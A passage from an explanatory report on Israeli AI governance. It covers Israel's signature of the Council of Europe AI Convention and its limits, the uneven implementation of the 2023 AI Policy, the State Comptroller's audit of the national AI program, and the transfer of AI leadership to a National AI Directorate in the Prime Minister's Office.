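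Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told the broadcaster that Israel would not apply the treaty to military operations, or its principles to the occupation. Mona Shtaya of the advocacy group Digital Action called it "profoundly ironic" that Israel was celebrating its signature. Her opinion article, *Israel is joining the first global AI convention; here's why that's dangerous*, makes the same case against Israel's participation.

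The main reply is that the exclusions apply to every party and that international law still governs the excluded activities. Much of the criticism was about the Convention as a whole. In March 2024, before the Council of Europe adopted the text, dozens of civil society groups wrote to the negotiators to oppose blanket exemptions for security and defense. They argued that nothing justified waiving the usual legal safeguards in those fields.

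The reply is correct about the text, but it offers little to the people affected. The laws of war already apply when an army uses AI to choose targets, and the Convention adds no right to information, no complaint procedure and no oversight body. Which law applies has also long been disputed. Israel maintains that the human rights treaties it has joined do not apply in the West Bank, but the International Court of Justice rejected that position in 2004. The Convention would not settle the dispute, and it lets each state specify the territory to which it will apply.

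The examples do not all fall under the same exclusion. Lavender is a matter of national defense, and Israel would almost certainly claim the security exemption for the checkpoint cameras. The convention still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and the Federmann Center thought this would probably include facial recognition. TRT World also described Mabat 2000, a police camera network in East Jerusalem. It could become a test case, because Israel could argue that the cameras protect national security, while critics could point to their use in everyday policing.

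Krieg also warned that governments could avoid the Convention by handing AI work to private contractors. The text largely prevents this by holding contractors that act for public authorities to the same standards. Whether work is exempt depends on its purpose, so a company that builds a targeting system for the army is exempt, just as the army is.

### Signed, but not in force

To become a party to the Convention, a state that has signed it must also ratify it, which means formally consenting to its terms. The Convention will take effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

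As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Four more ratifications were needed for the Convention to take effect. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the four have to come from member states, probably from outside the EU, since eucrim expects the EU to join on behalf of its own members. Even if all four had ratified in early December 2026, the Convention could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

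The Dutch database shows no ratification of the Convention by the UK or Norway, and France has not signed it. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly said that all three had ratified and that the Convention would take effect on 1 November 2025, a claim that has been widely shared.

Signing the AI convention placed one legal duty on Israel. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Israel is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but international lawyers widely regard this rule as customary law that applies to all states. The duty is weak, and Israel does not yet have to create an oversight body, give people new remedies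 or report to anyone.

Israel also has less influence than Gamliel's statement suggested. It helped write the Convention, but it would need to ratify it to become a member of the Conference of the Parties, which will make recommendations on how to interpret the text and can propose amendments.

For now, the signature has roughly the same practical effect as the political statements Israel has joined, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI. But in February 2023 Israel declined to support a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit hosted by the Dutch government, according to The Jewish Press (2023), although the United States and China both backed it.

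### Would ratification require new Israeli law?

Ratification would probably not require a general AI law. States may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can count. Under the explanatory report, guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures can also count where they suit the level of risk. This leaves room for the sectoral and soft regulation Israel prefers, especially if it chose the flexible option for private companies.

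Soft regulation alone would be harder to defend in the public sector, because the Convention requires effective remedies and voluntary principles do not provide them. Israel already has some of the protections it would need. A 1958 law generally requires officials to give reasons when they refuse a request, and people can challenge government decisions in court. The government would have to show that these protections also work when officials rely on a system they cannot explain. If the protections do not work in such cases, the government would need to issue binding instructions to ministries or amend the law.

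Oversight is the clearest gap. The Convention requires oversight bodies to have independence and "the necessary powers". The proposed AI Policy Coordination Center would lack both, because it would be an advisory body led by the ministry. The explanatory report allows states to give the task to existing bodies, including ones within government, if they are sufficiently independent. Israel could divide the work among the Privacy Protection Authority and other regulators, but some of them might need new legal powers.

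In Israel the cabinet normally ratifies treaties after presenting them to the Knesset. A treaty does not become domestic law unless the Knesset passes legislation, so a person could not simply sue under the Convention. But Israeli courts generally try to interpret laws in line with the country's international obligations, so judges could take a ratified Convention into account. Ratification could therefore give several of the 2023 AI Policy's ethical principles the influence on courts that its drafters had denied them.

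## What was carried out, and who runs AI policy now?

The ministry carried out the parts of the 2023 AI Policy that needed little money and no cabinet vote. It opened a small version of the AI Policy Coordination Center, brought regulators together in a forum and offered modest funding for sandboxes. In September 2025 the government handed the lead on AI to a new National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. The directorate is supposed to guide policy, but the regulators of each sector still have the power to make binding rules.

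### What became of the recommendations

The ministry founded the Center in early 2024 as the Governmental Knowledge and Coordination Center. It also handles data policy and the government's own use of AI, which the 2023 AI Policy left out. But in April 2025, the Israel Innovation Authority wrote that the Center still needed "to be reinforced" with expert civil servants, and still presented the Center's seven tasks as a proposal.

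Both recommended forums were only plans at that point. The regulators' forum had met twice by July 2025, when more than 150 officials, legal experts and industry leaders came to a session in Jerusalem, according to The Jerusalem Post. There is no sign that the forum for industry, academics and civil society ever started work.

The drafters wanted regulators to begin mapping the uses of AI in their sectors immediately. Sixteen months later, the authority still described the mapping as future work that would depend on the Center's priorities. The joint team on AI in finance came closest to doing it, but studied only one sector.

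The common risk-management tool does not seem to exist yet either. The closest is a draft guide to managing risk and using AI responsibly in the public sector, which the ministry, the National Digital Agency and the Justice Ministry released for comment in June 2025. Rita Golstein-Galperin (2025) of the Israel Democracy Institute describes it in *הטמעת בינה מלאכותית בשירות הציבורי הישראלי במבט השוואתי* ("Implementing AI in the Israeli public service from a comparative perspective"). The guide could help a ministry that wants to automate benefit decisions, but the tool proposed in 2023 was meant for companies and their regulators to share.

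The ministry made more progress on sandboxes. In July 2025 it announced a fund of NIS 1 million (about $300,000) for ministries and regulators that want to run one. Projects in fields such as health, education and transport have priority, and winners also get legal and technical help. The ministry supervises the scheme with the Innovation Authority, the Regulatory Authority and the finance and justice ministries.

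The Israel Innovation Authority had set out the method three months earlier. Officials look for a regulated field with commercial promise where rules are holding back active companies. They then narrow it to one problem, such as trials of driverless public transport, and check which rules they can lawfully relax and on what terms. The trial lasts about two years and gets harder in stages. The companies improve their products, while the regulator compares the risks it predicted with those that appear.

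The authority says Israel wants to bring companies in during early research and development, whereas sandboxes under the EU's AI Act are mainly for nearly finished products. Choosing heavily regulated fields partly answers the Israel Democracy Institute's objection that a sandbox offers little where few binding rules exist. But NIS 1 million will not pay for many two-year trials.

### AI projects inside government

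The ministry's work on the government's own use of AI has produced more results. Its August 2023 call for projects drew 33 proposals. In March 2024 the organizers chose nine, including a Labor Ministry system to check whether employees receive their legal rights and a Justice Ministry system for supervising nonprofit organizations.

The nonprofit registrar's work is one example of such a project. About 23,000 organizations a year need a certificate of proper management to qualify for public benefits or bid for government contracts. According to Golstein-Galperin, an AI system now checks their documents and flags signs of corruption or poor management, so inspectors can concentrate on the suspicious files. The average response time fell from 45 days to one hour, but that figure does not measure how many badly run organizations the system misses.

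A second call followed in July 2025. On 19 January 2026 the ministry and the National Digital Agency announced 13 more projects, with a total investment of about NIS 40 million, or roughly NIS 3 million each. The offices running them will also get training, advice from AI experts and regulatory guidance, according to ANI's *Israel Launches 13 AI Projects to Revolutionize Government Services*. The ministry was still co-leading this work three months after the Prime Minister's Office announced its own AI directorate.

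### Regulators act, but there is no general law

The regulators that have done most about AI already had legal powers and experienced staff. For example, the Bank of Israel issued a directive on model risk, and in April 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority set out how the existing Privacy Protection Law applies to AI systems. Because that law covers banks, hospitals and shops, the authority's position is closer to a rule for the whole economy than anything the innovation ministry has produced.

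Israel has no general AI law, and the government does not appear to have proposed one. Israel National News lists the eight main provisions of the 2026 national AI program, and none of them is a regulatory measure. The Directorate expects to pursue regulation that creates order without stifling innovation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI*. The ministry took a similar position in 2023.

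### The State Comptroller's audit

Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, examined the country's preparations for AI from June 2023 to March 2024 and published the results in November 2024. The audit covered the innovation, defense and finance ministries, the Innovation Authority, the committee that budgets higher education, and the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister. The auditors also made some checks at the National Digital Agency.

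The main finding in the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an English abstract, was that no body had overall responsibility for writing a national program, pooling the budgets and supervising the work. The innovation ministry should have been that body. It had the mandate from Resolution 212 and, from July 2022, an agreement with the head of the National Security Council. But the comptroller found that the ministry did not carry out its mandate after the government changed at the end of 2022. Farkash-HaCohen's national program stalled, and the ministry worked only on specific issues.

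The comptroller also criticized the National Security Council for never bringing the cabinet the recommendations from the plan led by Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania. Hundreds of experts had worked on the plan as volunteers for about two years.

By the end of 2023, when the first phase of the program ended, the participating bodies had signed agreements for only 40% of its budget. The comptroller's figures for the three largest parts differ widely:

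| Part of the first phase | Approved (NIS million) | Committed by end of 2023 (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language technology | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Researchers and training | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Whole first phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

Even these figures overstate the program's progress, because they count signed agreements, not completed work. For example, the language total includes NIS 37 million for a Hebrew and Arabic model, under a contract that the Defense Ministry's research directorate signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. The higher education committee awarded about 50 scholarships, although the experts had recommended about 1,000. After the second phase started late, the comptroller expected the partners to use only about 10% of its money in the first two years.

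The ministry was not directly to blame for most of the unspent money. The largest shortfall was in computing, where the comptroller faulted the defense research directorate and the Innovation Authority. The ministry could not direct the main spenders because the Telem forum was voluntary and had no budgetary authority. This lack of control over other bodies does not explain why the ministry let its own national plan lapse.

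The comptroller also pointed to Israel's fall in international rankings. In the Tortoise index, which compares national AI capabilities, Israel ranked twelfth in 2019, rose to fifth in 2020 and 2021, and then slipped to ninth, according to the full Hebrew report. The abstract misleadingly describes a drop from fifth to ninth between 2019 and 2024. The index had also grown from 62 countries to 83. The Oxford index of government readiness for AI better supports the criticism. Israel fell from 20th to 30th between 2020 and 2023, and from 35th to 68th on the part that measures government strategy and digital capability.

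The rankings have improved since. The Israel Innovation Authority's draft strategy, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), reports that Israel is back in seventh place in the Tortoise index for 2025. Its rank for government strategy alone rose from 47th in 2023 to 32nd in 2024 and 14th in 2025. The authority partly credits the new Directorate and promises of higher spending, though the first part of that rise came before the Directorate existed.

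On regulation, the comptroller praised the ministry for setting up its knowledge center but noted that the cabinet had still not approved the 2023 AI Policy. He wanted the innovation and justice ministries to update the policy's principles in line with the Council of Europe's Convention and submit them to the cabinet. He also wanted the ministries to assess whether Israel needed a law like the EU's or rules for individual sectors.

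The Israel Innovation Authority, one of the audited bodies, gave a more positive account. Five months after the audit came out, it wrote that the program was achieving impressive results "in all its defined areas of activity". The Education Ministry was more receptive to the audit. After the comptroller objected that the program left it out, the ministry announced plans to bring AI into the school curriculum and write its own AI strategy, according to a brochure by the State Comptroller of Israel (2024).

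On 15 January 2025, the Knesset's subcommittee on AI debated a motion titled "Israel is deteriorating in AI compared with the rest of the world". The minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025), list Farkash-HaCohen as the chair and one of the three sponsors. She had a stake in the debate because the stalled program was hers.

### The move to the Prime Minister's Office

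The comptroller wanted the ministry to finish the 2022 plan and lead the work, with the prime minister supervising through the National Security Council. Netanyahu chose instead to move the job to his own office. He set up a committee under Yaakov Nagel, a former head of that council, to draft a plan and propose a new agency, as reported in JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee*. The committee recommended spending at least NIS 25 billion over five years, most of it on computing.

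The cabinet adopted the committee's main ideas on 21 September 2025 in Resolution 3375, but not its budget, according to Golstein-Galperin's comparison of the two texts. The resolution set up the Directorate as a unit of the Prime Minister's Office to coordinate and guide the government's work on AI. Its head reports directly to the prime minister. The resolution provided 20 posts and NIS 120 million until the end of 2026, but only NIS 15 million a year after that. It left the cost of the national plan itself for later talks with the finance minister.

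Some of the money came from cuts across other ministries. The Nagel committee had warned against taking the new body's posts and budget from other bodies, because this would make it hard to achieve anything quickly.

The innovation ministry lost staff as well as authority. The resolution transferred its post for a senior head of AI to the Prime Minister's Office. This was evidently the job that the cabinet had in December 2023 allowed the ministry to fill without a tender. The National Digital Agency, the ministry's partner on the public-sector projects, also moved from the Economy Ministry to the Prime Minister's Office.

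On 12 October 2025 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Erez Askal would head the Directorate. Askal, a reserve brigadier general, had commanded Unit 9900, the army's visual intelligence unit. The government appointed him without a tender too. The Civil Service Commission justified this by citing the urgency of the task and classifying the job as a security position. Calcalist's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy* accepts that he may have been the best candidate, but argues that a proper selection would have taken only a few weeks.

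The cabinet had set a 120-day deadline for the national plan, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* (2025). It first approved a preliminary work plan on 17 May 2026, almost five months late. The plan has three parts: academic talent, computing and centers for developing AI applications. The computing part would give universities and the public sector access to 5,000 advanced processors a year from 2027 to 2032, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*.

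The full 2026 national AI program followed on 16 June. It set a target of 100,000 processors for use in Israel and included a national quantum computer, AI training from school to the workplace, and a long-term policy for changes in the labor market. The cabinet also wanted to focus on cybersecurity, where Israel is already strong, and on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as robots. Netanyahu and Askal launched the program on 9 August, eleven weeks before the election.

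On 9 November, after the election, the Directorate announced a national AI institute. It will work on nine national challenges, including health care, aging and education, and aims to carry out five missions within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). The first national AI program had also included an institute, which would have done basic research, published academic papers and relied on donations for at least 80% of its budget. The new institute is instead supposed to connect government, universities, companies and investors, and to produce working applications.

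### Who holds regulation, and who speaks for Israel abroad

Calcalist describes Resolution 3375 as overturning the mandate that the innovation minister received in 2021. This is right about leadership. According to The Jerusalem Post, when the Prime Minister's Office presented the Directorate, it listed regulation among the areas the new body would promote, along with infrastructure, research and Israel's international standing.

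The Directorate can advise ministries and propose policy, but it still cannot tell a bank or a hospital how to use AI. Binding rules have to come from the sector's regulator or the Knesset. The cabinet told Askal to examine whether he needed powers in law, but it did not promise the Directorate any.

The ministry keeps its place in the Telem forum and its share in the public-sector projects. The future of its knowledge center is less clear. The Directorate's job now overlaps with the Center's, and unless the two divide the work, regulators could get advice from both.

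It has also become less clear who represents Israel abroad on AI. Resolution 212 gave the innovation minister that job, but international alliances are now part of the program that the Directorate leads. Yet Gamliel presented Israeli AI to the foreign diplomats in September 2026. The Prime Minister's Office will probably take the larger role as agreements turn to computer chips and access to advanced models. The Israel Innovation Authority names Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that Israel joined early, as a way to secure both.

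### The case for central control, and the doubts

The government's main argument is that AI affects too many fields for one small ministry to lead. The Prime Minister's Office told Calcalist that it had placed the Directorate there because of AI's consequences for the economy, society, national security and Israel's standing in the world. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich added that there was "no time to wait". Askal has since argued, in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, that Israel needs its own AI capabilities and data centers to keep its independence.

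The audit supports part of this. Israel did lack a body with authority over the whole program, and the ministry had been given four years to become one. Ben-Israel and Matania had already called for a dedicated directorate in 2020. But according to Calcalist, some officials suspected another motive for the move, which was to give Netanyahu, rather than Gamliel, control of a budget that was likely to grow.

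By August 2026 the doubts were about whether the Directorate could do the job. The most detailed criticism, Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, appeared nine days after the launch. Globes counted the plan as the fourth national AI plan since 2019 and found no itemized budget in it. The smaller measures included 30 hours of AI lessons a year for eighth and ninth graders and a drive to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, three of whom had agreed to come.

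The Directorate's budget was far too small for its processor targets. Globes put the 2026 budget at NIS 3 billion, roughly $1 billion. At the price Globes quoted, 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors would cost $13.5 billion. The Directorate and Finance Ministry officials were reportedly willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more for government and universities, and to encourage private companies to buy the rest. Israel's only civilian supercomputer, run by the Innovation Authority, had about 4,000. The electricity regulator had also paused approvals of grid connections for new data centers for four months.

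Responsibility was also still divided. The government had put the Innovation Authority in charge of quantum computing, and the authority had already invited proposals for an Israeli quantum computer by 2029. The Directorate then issued its own tender without stating a budget. A senior figure in the field told Globes that the lack of coordination was "embarrassing potential foreign partners". The Finance Ministry's budget department also objected that both the Telem forum and the Directorate were responsible for buying processors, although another part of the ministry was helping the Directorate to buy them.

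The first national AI program had also lost its director, Ziv Katzir, and its chief scientific adviser, Yoav Shoham, who both resigned. On 19 August, a day after the Globes article, the Israel Innovation Authority (2026) announced that it had appointed Assaf Horowitz vice president for AI to help carry out the national strategy in the high-tech sector. The appointment could improve cooperation with the Directorate, but it also gave Israel another senior official in charge of AI.

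The Directorate's future is uncertain because it too rests only on a cabinet decision. Golstein-Galperin points to the National Economic Council, which the government created the same way in 2006. The legislation that was supposed to follow had still not been passed nineteen years later. The government that Eisenkot is forming could therefore keep the Directorate, shrink it or return its work to the ministry.
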